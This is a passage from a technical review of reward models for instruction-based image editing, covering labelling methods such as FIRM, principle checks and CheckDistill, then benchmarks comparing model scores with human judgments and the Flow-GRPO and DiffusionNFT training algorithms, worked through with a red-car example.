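The paper does not give the number of pairs in this test, but all six percentages fit a total of 194. If that is the total, the best method agreed with people on 145 pairs without reasoning and 123 with it. That 22-pair gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the three-pair gap between the two written scores easily could be.

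The method loses detail because one rating covers the whole edit. The prompt defines only the ends of the scale, with 0 meaning the wrong object changed or the edit failed completely, and 5 meaning the edit met all the requirements and looks good. A half-painted car and a red car in a damaged street could both score near 3, and the reward would not distinguish between the two faults.

### Describing the differences before judging them

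Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Trust Your Critic* that vision-language models describe edits better than they grade them. A model asked to grade an edit may overlook a changed detail that it would have mentioned if asked what was different. Their framework, FIRM (Faithful Image Reward Modeling), therefore separates the two tasks when it produces training labels.

One model lists the obvious differences between the source and edited images, then compares them again in detail, including the number, shape, texture and position of objects, and combines its answers into one description. A second model receives this description along with both images and the instruction. It gives two scores from 1 to 5: execution, for how well the edit follows the instruction, and consistency, for how well it preserves what should stay the same. For the red car, the description might mention that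 the car is now red and that a bicycle has disappeared from the pavement. The second model then doesn't have to find the missing bicycle itself while scoring the edit.

Under the consistency instructions, an edit scores 5 if it changes only what the user requested. One significant unintended change, or one or two minor ones, lowers the score to 4, and four or more significant changes lower it to 2. Small differences in lighting, shadow and reflection don't count, and neither do direct physical consequences of the edit. For example, a shop window that now reflects a red car doesn't lower the score, even though the user's request doesn't say whether the reflection should change.

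These rules also leave visual quality unscored. The execution prompt tells the model to ignore realism and rendering quality, and the consistency prompt exempts small changes in image quality. A flat red patch that neatly covers the car could therefore get full marks for both.

Zhao and colleagues collected 190,174 examples for execution and 180,102 for consistency, all from public editing datasets. Such datasets contain few bad edits, since their makers tried to remove them. To get more low scores, Zhao and colleagues rewrote some instructions to no longer match the edited image. For example, an edited picture of a red car might be paired with the instruction "make the car green". After this step, 49,819 execution examples had a score of 1, almost as many as the 49,995 with a score of 5.

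Rewriting an instruction creates a clear mismatch with the edited image, but this differs from the mistakes editors make. The red car is still a well-made edit for the wrong request. Half-painted bodywork and slightly too faint colors are harder to grade, and rewriting instructions doesn't create more examples of them.

The reward model that Zhao and colleagues trained on these labels, FIRM-Edit-8B, is a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters. It is prompted separately for execution and consistency, and each time it gives short reasoning and a score without describing the differences. The slow comparison happens only during labelling, and the smaller model learns to give similar scores without it. Zhao and colleagues state that the descriptions bring the labels closer to expert judgments, but they report no comparison of labels made with and without them. It is therefore unclear how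 much of the model's accuracy comes from the descriptions and how much from the large training set.

### Breaking the request into checks

Another approach uses the request to list what should and shouldn't change before looking at the result. *Leveraging Verifier-Based Reinforcement Learning in Image Editing*, the other paper with a framework called Edit-R1, uses the vision-language model Seed-1.5-VL to turn each request into a short set of principles. "Keep" principles cover what must stay the same, "follow" principles cover the requested changes, and "quality" principles cover the general condition of the image. For the street photo, they might require that the shop sign stay as it was, that all the bodywork be red, and that the paint look real. The reward model checks each principle in writing and then gives one overall score.

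Guo and colleagues trained this reward model in two stages. In the first stage, three editors produced about 2 million edits for 200,000 requests, half of them chosen because they were difficult. Several vision-language models wrote candidate evaluations of the edits. Seed-1.5-VL then rechecked every principle in each evaluation, and the evaluation with the most accurate checks became the training example.

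In the second stage, annotators compared pairs of edits, which produced about 10,000 preferences. A preference between two images does not show which written evaluation of an image is right, so Guo and colleagues needed a way to derive rewards for evaluations from preferences. Their reward model writes several evaluations of each image, each ending in a score. An evaluation of the preferred image is rewarded according to the fraction of the other image's scores that its own score exceeds. Suppose four evaluations of the preferred red car end in 5, 4, 3 and 2, and four evaluations of the other car end in 4, 3, 3 and 2. The evaluation ending in 5 exceeds all four of the other car's scores, so its reward is 1. The one ending in 4 exceeds three of them and gets 0.75, and the remaining two get 0.25 and 0.

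Training subtracts the group's average reward, which is 0.5 here, and makes evaluations with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. An evaluation of the other car gets a higher reward when more of the preferred car's scores are above its own score. Guo and colleagues call this method Group Contrastive Preference Optimization. On their own test of human preferences, it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 75.4% to 82.2%. Most of the model's training uses machine labels, but it performs best when some human preferences are included.

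*CheckDistill*, by Yaqi Cai and colleagues, makes the requirements more specific. Gemini 3.0 Flash receives the source image and the instruction, but none of the edited images, and writes a checklist of separate requirements. The reward model gives four scores from 0 to 9, and the checklist covers three of them. The questions for the red car below are invented.

| Score | What it measures | Possible check |
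|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | The requested change | Is all the bodywork red? |
| Attribute preservation | Other features of the edited object | Are the wheels and the number plate unchanged? |
| Context preservation | Everything else in the picture | Is the lettering over the shop door the same? |
| Perceptual quality | Realism and naturalness | None: the same general criteria apply to every image |

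The grader scores all candidate edits of the same photo against the same checklist, so it can't penalize a changed shop sign in one edit and ignore it in the next. But the checklist contains only what Gemini included. If it omits the bicycle on the pavement, the grader may miss the bicycle's disappearance, whereas FIRM's open comparison of the two images could catch it.

Gemini answers the questions for each edit, explains its answers and assigns the scores. Cai and colleagues then compare the ranking from these scores with human preferences between the same edits, and keep only the largest set of candidates for which the two agree. Human judgments therefore influence this training set too, because they are used to filter the machine labels. The final dataset has about 40,000 samples, half of them built on the EditReward data.

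Running a checklist for every image would be slow during editor training, so Cai and colleagues train the reward model to score edits without one. After some initial fine-tuning, they use two copies of the model. The teacher receives the images, the instruction, the checklist, and Gemini's answers and explanations. The student receives only the images and the instruction, and produces four scores. Training moves the student's probabilities at each step towards the teacher's. Only the student is used afterwards.

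The teacher can be wrong even with the evidence, so its influence on each score depends on how close its expected score is to the label. A perfect match gets a weight of 1.2, and the maximum error of 9 points gets 0.8. This correction is mild, since a teacher that is 4.5 points off still gets a weight of 1.0.

Like the method in UniWorld-V2, the finished model takes a weighted mean of the probabilities of the possible digits, but it does so separately for instruction following (IF), attribute preservation (AP), context preservation (CP) and perceptual quality (PQ). It then combines the four means:

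reward = (0.4·IF + 0.35·AP + 0.25·CP)^0.8 × PQ^0.2

Because CheckDistill adds the first three scores, an editor could earn a substantial reward without making the edit. An exact copy of the source should get 0 for instruction following and 9 for everything else, so the sum in parentheses is 5.4 and the reward is about 6.0 out of 9. A competent attempt would still earn more. EditScore's formula gives an exact copy a 0 if the model detects that the car is still blue.

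### Does written reasoning make the scores better?

Researchers disagree about whether a scoring model should give its reasoning before a score. Luo and colleagues require a justification because it raised EditScore-7B's accuracy from 62.1% to 65.9% of pairs. Li and colleagues reject reasoning as computationally demanding and biased. Zhao and colleagues describe scores read from probabilities without reasoning as noisy and confusing. The accuracies below come from three different sets of human preferences, so only the two figures in the same row can be compared.

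| Scoring model | How the score is read | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditScore-7B | Written number | 62.1% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Written number | 69.5% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5 | Written number | 74.1% | 75.5% |
| Untrained model (UniWorld-V2) | Written number | 60.8% | 62.4% |
| Untrained model (UniWorld-V2) | Weighted mean | 74.7% | 63.4% |
| Seed-1.6-VL with principles | Written number | 69.4% | 77.2% |
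| Fine-tuned 7B Qwen with principles | Written number | 70.9% | 75.4% |

Reasoning raised accuracy in every row where the model wrote its score as a number, though some gains were small. GPT-4.1's gain was about 12 of the benchmark's 1,238 pairs. The figures for the fine-tuned Qwen model may also combine two changes, because Guo and colleagues use "verify" both for checking principles and for filtering the training examples. Still, accuracy fell only in the row with the weighted mean, where the drop was large.

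Li and colleagues suggest that this loss comes from self-persuasion, in which a model that has written a long argument bases its score more on the argument than on the picture. EditScore's assessment of the orange cat fits this explanation, since the justification contained a false claim and the score matched it. But if self-persuasion were the main problem, reasoning should have harmed the written scores too, and they rose slightly in the same experiment.

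A simpler explanation is that reasoning removes the information that the weighted mean uses. Before reasoning, the model may spread its probabilities over scores of 3, 4 and 5. After it has written "the car is completely red and the street is unchanged", almost all the probability falls on 5. The mean is then close to a whole number, so many pairs are almost tied. The results fit this account. Without reasoning, the weighted mean agreed with people 14 percentage points more often than the written score did, but with reasoning the difference was only 1 point. Li and colleagues mention that reasoning skews the distribution of rewards, but they did not test the two explanations against each other.

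After reasoning, the uncertainty remains as variation between justifications, since another run might start with the garbled sign and end in a 3. Averaging several runs, as EditScore does, captures some of this variation. In Luo and colleagues' tests, averaging four runs helped more than the reasoning itself (6.8 points against 3.8). It is unclear whether averaging runs or reading the probabilities is more accurate for the same amount of computation, because Luo and colleagues did not try reading the probabilities and Li and colleagues did not try averaging several justifications.

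The models were also trained differently. EditScore learned from GPT-4.1's reasons as well as its scores, so it had practice writing useful justifications. Luo and colleagues don't specify whether they trained a separate version to give scores directly. If they instead told the trained model to skip its reasoning, the comparison put direct scoring at a disadvantage. The model in UniWorld-V2 was not trained for either format.

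Zhao and colleagues instead judged the scores by training an editor with them. When they trained Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 using the scoring method from UniWorld-V2 with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model, the editor's score on GEdit-Bench fell from 7.54 to 4.06. Li and colleagues had trained the same editor with a scoring model of the same size, and its score had risen to 7.74. Zhao and colleagues don't explain the difference. Their run shows that this kind of training can fail badly, but the cause may lie in the training settings. Their own, more successful reward also came from a different, fine-tuned model with separate scores for execution and consistency, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

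CheckDistill uses reasoning during training, but the finished model gives its scores directly. Cai and colleagues report an aggregate accuracy of 82.9% on EditReward-Bench (BAAI). On the same benchmark, Guo and colleagues' model, which writes out its reasoning, reached 78.2%, and EditScore-7B with four runs reached 72.7%. A model can evidently score well on this benchmark without writing out its reasoning first. But CheckDistill builds on newer base models than the other two, so its lead can't be attributed solely to skipping the written reasoning.

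## Which qualities of an edit do reward models judge well, and which badly?

A reward model can agree with people on most pairs of edits and still regularly miss one kind of fault. For example, when an edit is supposed to change only a blue car's color, the model might catch every car that is still blue but overlook a changed shop sign. Researchers look for such weaknesses by comparing a model's scores with human judgments of the same edits. In some benchmarks, people judged separately how well an edit followed the instruction and how well it preserved the rest of the image, so researchers can see which of the two a model judges worse.

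### Four ways to compare scores with human judgments

Suppose people rate four versions of the red car from 1 to 5, and a reward model scores the same images on the same scale.

| Edit | Human score | Model score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4.0 |
| B | 4 | 4.5 |
| C | 2 | 3.5 |
| D | 1 | 3.0 |

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the edit that people preferred gets the higher score. Four images form six pairs, and the model misorders only A and B, so its accuracy is 83%. A stricter test requires all six pairs to be in the right order, so the model fails it.

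Spearman's rank correlation compares the two orders as a whole. It is 1 if they are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Here it is 0.8. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the model's score and the human score, here 1.25 points. The error is large because the model gives even the worst edit a 3. The other three measures depend only on the order of the scores, so this leniency doesn't affect them.

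### Preservation is harder to judge than instruction following

Luo and colleagues built EditReward-Bench (BAAI) to test each quality separately. It covers 13 types of edit and 11 editors, from the older MagicBrush to GPT-Image-1. Experts ranked five edits of the same picture three times, once each for instruction following, preservation and overall quality. They could place similar edits in the same tier, and the benchmark includes only pairs from different tiers. It has 944 pairs for instruction following, 890 for preservation and 1,238 for overall quality.

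Two experts discussed each set of edits until they agreed on a ranking. To check this procedure, Luo and colleagues compared four experts working alone with four pairs. On their strictest measure, the experts working alone reached 82.9% agreement on preservation and the pairs reached 95.0%. Agreement on instruction following rose less, from 90.3% to 93.3%. People evidently miss unwanted changes too, and a second person helps to find them.

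The table shows how often each model gave the higher score to the edit that the experts preferred.

| Model | Instruction following | Preservation | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 66.9% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.3% | 56.0% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.3% | 60.2% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 54.0% | 43.5% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.8% | 32.5% | 43.2% |
| EditScore-7B, one run | 59.2% | 59.1% | 65.9% |
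| EditScore-7B, four runs | 72.2% | 72.0% | 72.7% |
| EditScore-72B, one run | 63.5% | 58.6% | 70.3% |
| EditScore-72B, four runs | 75.5% | 73.5% | 76.3% |

The five general-purpose models at the top all do worst on preservation, scoring 7 to 14 points lower than on instruction following. Luo and colleagues explain that preservation requires a detailed comparison of two images. If the instruction is to make a car red, a model can often tell from the edited image alone whether the car is red. But to check whether the rest of the street has changed, it has to compare every part of the edited image with the source, because the instruction doesn't indicate where unwanted changes might be.

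An experiment by Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *IE-Critic-R1*, supports the idea that judges need the source image as well as the edited one. They had 15 people rate each of almost 4,000 edits and tested how well models could predict the average rating. A Qwen2.5-VL-7B judge reached a correlation of 0.63 when it received only the edited image and a caption, and 0.82 when it received the source image, the edited image and the instruction. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of the source image from that of the instruction.

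### How tied scores lower the results

Some accuracies on EditReward-Bench (BAAI) are below the 50% expected from random guessing, and Luo and colleagues describe Qwen2.5-VL-72B as worse than random chance at judging preservation. But a model can fall below 50% without usually scoring the worse edit higher, because the benchmark counts every tie as wrong. Random guessing never produces a tie, whereas a model that gives whole-number scores often gives two edits the same one. If it ties on 40% of the pairs and orders 70% of the others correctly, its accuracy is 42%.

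The gains from averaging several runs fit this explanation. Averaging four runs raised EditScore-7B's accuracy by 13 points for both instruction following and preservation, but by only 7 points for overall quality. The overall score combines several marks, so a single run can already produce many different values, which should leave fewer ties for averaging to break. But averaging also reduces random error, and the paper doesn't report how many ties there were.

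Fine-tuning raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy on preservation from 43.5% to 58.6%, and averaging four runs raised it to 73.5%, so training and averaging each contributed about half of the improvement. EditScore-72B scored below GPT-5 (66.9%) with one run and above it with four, but the table has no four-run results for the general-purpose models. Its lead may therefore be partly due to the extra computation.

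An appendix to the same paper repeats the table with different figures, without explanation. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scores 51.0% for preservation there instead of 43.5%, and GPT-5 scores 68.7% instead of 66.9%. The general-purpose models are weakest on preservation in both versions, but differences of a few points between models are not reliable.

### Errors on an absolute scale

FIRM-Bench, from Zhao and colleagues, measures how far a model's scores are from human scores, so ties don't matter. Its editing part has 301 examples for instruction following and 256 for preservation. Human experts scored each example from 1 to 5, and Zhao and colleagues selected the examples so that each score was about equally common. A judge that always answered 3 would therefore have a mean error of about 1.2 points, a baseline for the results below.

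| Model | Error, instruction following | Error, preservation | Error, all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering 3 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 1.16 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.74 | 1.04 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.66 | 1.12 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| FIRM-Edit-8B | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-8B judge preservation barely better than a model that always answers 3. Leniency alone can cause a large error, as in the example of the four cars, and a judge that was equally lenient towards every edit would still rank them correctly. But Zhao and colleagues report that the general-purpose Qwen3-VL models often overlook small changes and give scores that are too high. This leniency favors damaged images over intact ones, so it also affects the ranking.

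FIRM-Edit-8B, a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, has about a third less error than the original model on preservation (0.73 against 1.12) and a fifth less on instruction following. Gemini 3 Pro has even less error on preservation without any training for this task, and its errors on the two qualities are almost equal. This suggests that the other models' weakness on preservation isn't inherent to general-purpose models, although the evidence comes from only 256 examples.

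### Which types of edit are hardest to judge

On EditReward-Bench (BAAI), models judge preservation worst when the request is to add, remove or replace an object. GPT-5's accuracy is 53.8% for these edits, compared with 71.4% for changes of appearance (such as a new color or style) and 74.1% for changes to the scene. EditScore-72B with four runs shows the same pattern, at 63.9%, 77.8% and 79.7%. This may be because most editors leave nearly all of the picture unchanged when they remove, for example, a hat, so the experts' preferences depend on very small differences.

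Luo and colleagues also report EditScore's accuracy on overall quality for each type of edit. The table shows the types with the highest and lowest accuracy, along with style changes.

| Type of edit | EditScore-7B, one run | EditScore-7B, four runs | EditScore-72B, four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting an object | 86.0% | 79.1% | 90.7% |
| Changing text | 73.6% | 85.8% | 86.8% |
| Removing an object | 81.0% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
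| Several edits in one request | 51.9% | 57.1% | 76.6% |
| Changing a pose or movement | 57.8% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| Changing the style | 65.8% | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| Retouching a portrait | 28.4% | 56.9% | 50.5% |

Portraits are by far the hardest. In one example, the instruction was "Make the man handsome" and the editor subtly smoothed his skin. EditScore reported no visible difference and gave the edit 0 out of 25 for semantic consistency. This made the overall score 0, even though the edit got 20 out of 25 for visual quality. If several subtle retouches of the same portrait all get 0, every pair ties and counts as wrong, which may explain why the accuracy fell to 28.4%.

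Luo and colleagues attribute the difficulty to vision-language models missing very fine detail and to people disagreeing about beauty, which makes the training labels inconsistent. The larger model did no better than the smaller one with four runs. But the benchmark has only about 95 pairs per type of edit on average, so a difference of 6 points is about six pairs.

Judging movement edits is a less persistent weakness. Averaging four runs raised the small model's accuracy on them from 57.8% to 73.3%, close to its accuracy across all edits. A larger model helped much more than averaging did on requests that combine several edits, which Luo and colleagues note are rare in current training data.

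The evidence on text edits is contradictory. EditScore judged them very well, but Wu and colleagues found that their own model, EditReward, had low accuracy on pairs made from Open Images photos, which they hadn't used for training. Its accuracy was 47.83% on 253 pairs with text edits and 45.41% on 185 pairs with style edits, compared with 45.50% and 35.79% for GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues point to the known difficulty vision-language models have with reading text in images, and the small images that EditReward receives make this harder.

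EditReward and EditScore judged different images, probably under different scoring rules, so these results don't show that EditReward is much worse at judging text. The paper doesn't give a chance level for the Open Images test, so 47.83% could be slightly worse than guessing or much better.

### Ranking three or four edits at once

Wu and colleagues built a stricter benchmark, EditReward-Bench (Waterloo), from 500 groups of edits that three experts had scored for instruction following and visual quality. In choosing the groups, they favored those whose edits had similar scores. Each group contains two to four edits, and the table gives the percentage of groups in which each model ranked every pair correctly.

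| Model | Two edits | Three edits | Four edits | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.81 | 11.33 | 1.35 | 13.84 |
| GPT-4o | 45.69 | 27.33 | 7.31 | 28.31 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52.43 | 33.33 | 13.51 | 33.47 |
| GPT-5 | 57.53 | 38.51 | 12.84 | 37.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.61 | 39.86 | 12.16 | 38.02 |
| EditReward (MiMo-VL) | 56.45 | 42.67 | 11.49 | 38.42 |

The low figures are mostly due to the rule that a model must get every pair in a group right. Three edits form three pairs and four edits form six. If a model got each pair right 70% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would rank 34% of the groups of three correctly (0.7³) and 12% of the groups of four (0.7⁶). Real mistakes aren't independent, because a model that correctly scores A above B and B above C must also score A above C. But the calculation shows how a model can judge pairs fairly well and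 still get most groups of four wrong.

Random guessing on two edits succeeds only about one time in four, rather than the expected half, which suggests that the test also allows answers such as a tie. GPT-5's 57.53% on two edits therefore can't be compared directly with its 75.5% on EditReward-Bench (BAAI).

EditReward's overall lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash is 0.4 points, or about two groups out of 500. The best models are similarly close when ranking four edits. Most percentages in the four-edit column fit a total of 148 groups, of which Gemini 2.0 Flash would have ranked 20 correctly and EditReward 17. EditReward also had an advantage because the test groups came from the same collection as its training data and were scored under the same guidelines. The benchmark gives no separate accuracy for instruction following and visual quality, so it can't show which one causes the mistakes.

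### How close the models come to human agreement

Wu and colleagues also tested their model on three public benchmarks and found no overlap between these and EditReward's training data. The first two columns below give accuracy on pairs of edits. The last gives rank correlation with human scores, multiplied by 100.

| Judge | GenAI-Bench | AURORA-Bench | ImagenHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.90 | 33.43 | – |
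| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40.48 | 38.62 | 18.59 |
| GPT-4o | 53.54 | 50.81 | 38.21 |
| GPT-5 | 59.61 | 47.27 | 40.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.01 | 47.63 | 41.62 |
| EditReward (Qwen2.5-VL) | 63.97 | 59.50 | 36.18 |
| EditReward (MiMo-VL) | 65.72 | 63.62 | 35.20 |
| One person compared with another | – | – | 41.84 |

EditReward has the highest accuracy on both sets of pairs, but it trails the three proprietary models on ImagenHub. This may be because EditReward was trained on pairs of edits of the same photo. GenAI-Bench uses the same kind of comparison, but the rank correlation on ImagenHub also depends on the order of scores for different requests.

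EditReward's lead on AURORA-Bench may be smaller than it looks, because an appendix lists the Qwen version's score on the benchmark's pairs as 53.33 instead of 59.50, with no explanation for the difference.

Gemini 2.5 Flash almost matches the correlation between people on ImagenHub, but that correlation is only 41.84, so coming close to it doesn't require near-perfect judgment. Raters could choose only 0, 0.5 or 1, so many edits share a score and a small disagreement can change the order considerably. Wu and colleagues call the human figure a practical upper bound, but a model could exceed it, because the average of several people's ratings is less noisy than one person's.

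The results of Qu and colleagues show how much the labels matter. Their model, IE-Critic-R1, reached a correlation of 0.87 with the average rating from 15 people. The correlation is high partly because the model had trained on four fifths of the collection that the test came from. Still, the contrast with ImagenHub is a reason not to compare correlations from different benchmarks.

The order of the images can also affect a judge's accuracy. When Wu and colleagues arranged the pairs in GenAI-Bench so that the better edit was always on the left, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose correctly in 55.28% of cases, compared with 50.16% when the better edit was always on the right. GenAI-Bench therefore shuffles the positions. A reward model that scores each edit separately, as EditReward does, can't have this bias.

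### The best accuracy in 2026

CheckDistill now has the best published result among open models on EditReward-Bench (BAAI), at 82.9%, compared with 76.3% for EditScore-72B with four runs. It still misjudges about one pair in six. *CheckDistill* claims a lead only over other open models, so a recent proprietary model may be more accurate.

CheckDistill's lead has two possible causes besides better judgment. The model's scores are averages of the possible marks, weighted by the probability it gives each mark, so they almost never tie, which helps on this benchmark. Its training data may also contain some of the test's requests, because half of it comes from the EditReward collection. That collection and the test by Luo and colleagues both draw on GEdit-Bench and ImgEdit-Bench.

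CheckDistill was less accurate on two newer benchmarks, scoring 72.3% on MMRB2 and 56.7% on MER-Bench, but it again outperformed the other open models. The lower score on MER-Bench may be partly because the test is stricter, as it includes groups of three and four edits as well as pairs.

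## How does policy optimization change a flow-based editor?

A reward model scores a finished image, but a flow-based editor makes that image in many small steps, and the score doesn't show which step to change or how. The two main algorithms for this problem are Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT. Flow-GRPO adds randomness to each step, then makes the random choices that led to high scores more likely. DiffusionNFT uses only the finished images as training examples, moving the editor towards the high-scoring ones and away from the low-scoring ones. Researchers developed both for text-to-image models, but the algorithms work the same way for editors.

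### Adding randomness to each step

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapted group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method for training language models, to flow models. A language model picks each word at random according to a set of probabilities, so training can raise the probabilities of the words in good answers. A flow-based editor normally starts from random noise, but the predicted velocity then fully determines every step, so there are no alternative steps for training to make more likely. If one attempt gives a red car and another a blue one, the difference comes entirely from the starting noise.

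Liu and colleagues point to two problems with this. GRPO needs the probability of each step, which is expensive to compute for a deterministic sampler. The sampler also explores too little, because the starting noise is its only source of variety. They therefore replace the ordinary differential equation (ODE) that normally generates the image with a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which adds fresh noise along the way. For a step of size h, the new rule is:

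xₜ₋ₕ = xₜ − h·v − (σ²h / 2t)·n + σ√h·ε

Here v is the predicted velocity, ε is fresh random noise and σ controls how random the step is. The quantity n = xₜ + (1 − t)·v is the editor's estimate of the noise already in the picture. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) describes the step as the ordinary step minus some of the predicted noise plus some new noise.

The earlier single-number example shows the effect. At t = 0.25 the mixture was 0.5 and the velocity was −1.2, so n is 0.5 + 0.75 × (−1.2) = −0.4, which matches the noise value in that example. The ordinary sampler always gives 0.56 after a step of size 0.05. Liu and colleagues set σ = a·√(t / (1 − t)) and mostly use a noise level a of 0.7, which makes σ about 0.40 here. The correction raises 0.56 to 0.567, and the fresh noise has a standard deviation of 0.09, so the next value will usually lie between about 0.48 and 0.66.

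The amounts of noise removed and added have to balance. At time t the mixture contains noise with a variance of t². Subtracting the predicted noise lowers this variance by about σ²h, and the fresh noise adds σ²h back. The picture then has as much noise as the editor was trained to handle at that time, although some of it is new. The two samplers have the same marginal distributions, meaning that over many runs the noisy images at any given time have the same distribution, even though the individual paths differ. Liu and colleagues prove this using the Fokker-Planck equation, which describes how a distribution drifts and spreads over time.

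The proof assumes infinitely small steps. With 40 steps, the two samplers gave images that looked the same, but with 10 steps the random sampler shifted colors and blurred fine details. At a noise level of a = 0.1, the reward improved slowly because the sampler explored too little, and raising a from 0.7 to 1.0 didn't help further. Even more noise damaged the images so badly that they all received a reward of zero, and training failed.

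### From rewards to an update

Flow-GRPO saves every intermediate image from a group of attempts at the same edit. It then converts each finished image's reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four images of a red car get rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.224, so their advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

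Comparing rewards within the group corrects for the difficulty of the request. A reward of 0.6 gives a positive advantage here, but it would give a negative one in a group where the other attempts scored 0.8. Older methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) train a second network to predict the expected reward. GRPO saves memory by using the group's average instead.

The next task is to make the steps behind the best car more likely. Because the fresh noise is normally distributed, so is the result of each step, with a mean m that depends on the editor's velocity and a variance of σ²h. The log-probability of the picture that the sampler drew is therefore:

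log p(xₜ₋ₕ) = −‖xₜ₋ₕ − m‖² / (2σ²h) + constant

Suppose the sampler drew 0.657 in the example above, one standard deviation above the mean of 0.567. If an update moves the mean to 0.576, the drawn value is 0.9 standard deviations away. The ratio of its new probability to its old one is e^((1 − 0.81)/2), or 1.10, so the editor is now about 10% more likely to draw that value again. For a whole image, the squared distance in the formula is the sum of the squared differences for all its numbers.

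Flow-GRPO maximizes the following quantity, averaged over every step of every image in the group, where ρ is this probability ratio and A the image's advantage:

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ) − λ·KL(new editor ‖ original editor)

In this formula, ε is a small fixed number, not random noise. The clip function limits the ratio to the range between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, the first term for the best car rises from 1.34 at a ratio of 1 to 1.61 at a ratio of 1.2, then stops rising. For the worst car, the term rises as the ratio falls to 0.8, then stops rising. These limits matter because the scores belong to images that the old editor made, and they become a poorer guide as the new editor moves away from it.

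The second term penalizes drifting from the model that training started with. HIVE's objective has a similar penalty, but Flow-GRPO can compute it exactly at each step, because both editors define normal distributions with the same variance:

KL = (h/2) · ( σ(1 − t)/(2t) + 1/σ )² · ‖v_new − v_original‖²

The penalty is thus a weighted squared difference between the two velocity predictions. Liu and colleagues tested its effect by training a text-to-image model to place the right objects in a picture. Accuracy reached 95% with or without the penalty, but a separate image-quality score fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without it and only to 4.01 with it. When they trained on a reward for human preference instead, removing the penalty did not reduce image quality, but the model produced almost identical pictures from different starting noise. The penalty slowed training in both cases.

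*DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains how Flow-GRPO's first update changes the editor. Suppose several attempts continue from the same noisy picture, each with different fresh noise. The update moves the editor's next picture towards the noise that preceded a high reward and away from the noise that preceded a low one. For example, if a slight random shift towards red at an early step led to a well-painted car, the editor learns to make that shift without relying on random noise.

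*AdaGRPO* (2026) uses the same random sampler, group advantages and clipped objective, so the basic method was still in use a year later.

### What a round of Flow-GRPO costs

When Luo and colleagues used EditScore to train the editor OmniGen2 with Flow-GRPO, they chose these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Source images and instructions per round | 24 |
| Attempts at each edit | 12 |
| Steps per image | 20 |
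| Noise level | 0.9 |
| Weight of the penalty (λ) | 0.04 |

One round therefore produces 288 images and takes 5,760 generation steps. The editor then processes the saved steps again during the update, this time with gradients, because the algorithm needs their new probabilities.

The easiest way to save training time is to generate images in fewer steps. Liu and colleagues used 10 steps instead of 40 during training and kept 40 for the finished model. Training was more than four times faster and reached the same reward. Cutting further to 5 steps did not reliably help. Images made in 10 steps look worse, but the advantages depend only on comparisons within a group, so damage that affects every image equally has little effect on them.

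This shortcut may be riskier for editing. If 10 steps blur the lettering on every shop sign, the reward model can't identify which attempts would have preserved it, and most reward models already judge preservation least accurately. The evidence that rough images are good enough comes from text-to-image models, which have no source image to preserve.

### DiffusionNFT: learning from finished images

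DiffusionNFT (Diffusion Negative-aware Fine-Tuning) needs no step probabilities. Zheng and colleagues train the editor on its own finished images in nearly the same way that supervised fine-tuning trains it on target images. The editor can make those images with any sampler, including the ordinary deterministic one, because training doesn't use the intermediate steps.

Li and colleagues use this algorithm in Edit-R1, their framework in *UniWorld-V2*. They generate each image in only 6 steps with DPM-Solver, a sampler that uses earlier velocity predictions to take larger steps accurately. Like Luo and colleagues, they make 12 attempts at each of 24 edits, so a round takes 1,728 generation steps instead of 5,760.

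The algorithm first converts each reward into a number r between 0 and 1:

r = ½ + ½ · clip( (reward − group mean) / Z, −1, 1 )

Z sets the scale. If Z is the group's standard deviation, the fraction is the advantage, and the rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 become r values of 0, 0.28, 0.72 and 1. Zheng and colleagues interpret r as the probability that an image counts as good.

The training procedure mixes each finished edit with fresh noise at a random time t, just as supervised fine-tuning does with a target image. The true velocity u is again the noise minus the image. The loss compares u with two velocities, both built from the predictions of the editor in training (v) and the older version that made the images (v_old):

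L = average of r·‖v⁺ − u‖² + (1 − r)·‖v⁻ − u‖²

v⁺ = (1 − β)·v_old + β·v

v⁻ = (1 + β)·v_old − β·v

At β = 1, the setting in Edit-R1, v⁺ is the new prediction and v⁻ is its mirror image across the old prediction. If the new prediction is 0.2 above the old one, v⁻ is 0.2 below the old one. Zheng and colleagues call these the implicit positive and negative policies because a single network defines both.

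To see why the loss improves the editor, suppose the old editor predicts a velocity of −1.0 for some part of a noisy picture. This is halfway between −1.2, which leads to a good red car, and −0.8, which leads to a car that is still blue.

- For the red car, r is 1, so only the first part of the loss counts. It is smallest when v is −1.2.
- For the blue car, r is 0, so only the second part counts. It is smallest when the mirrored velocity, 2 × (−1.0) − v, equals −0.8. This also happens when v is −1.2.

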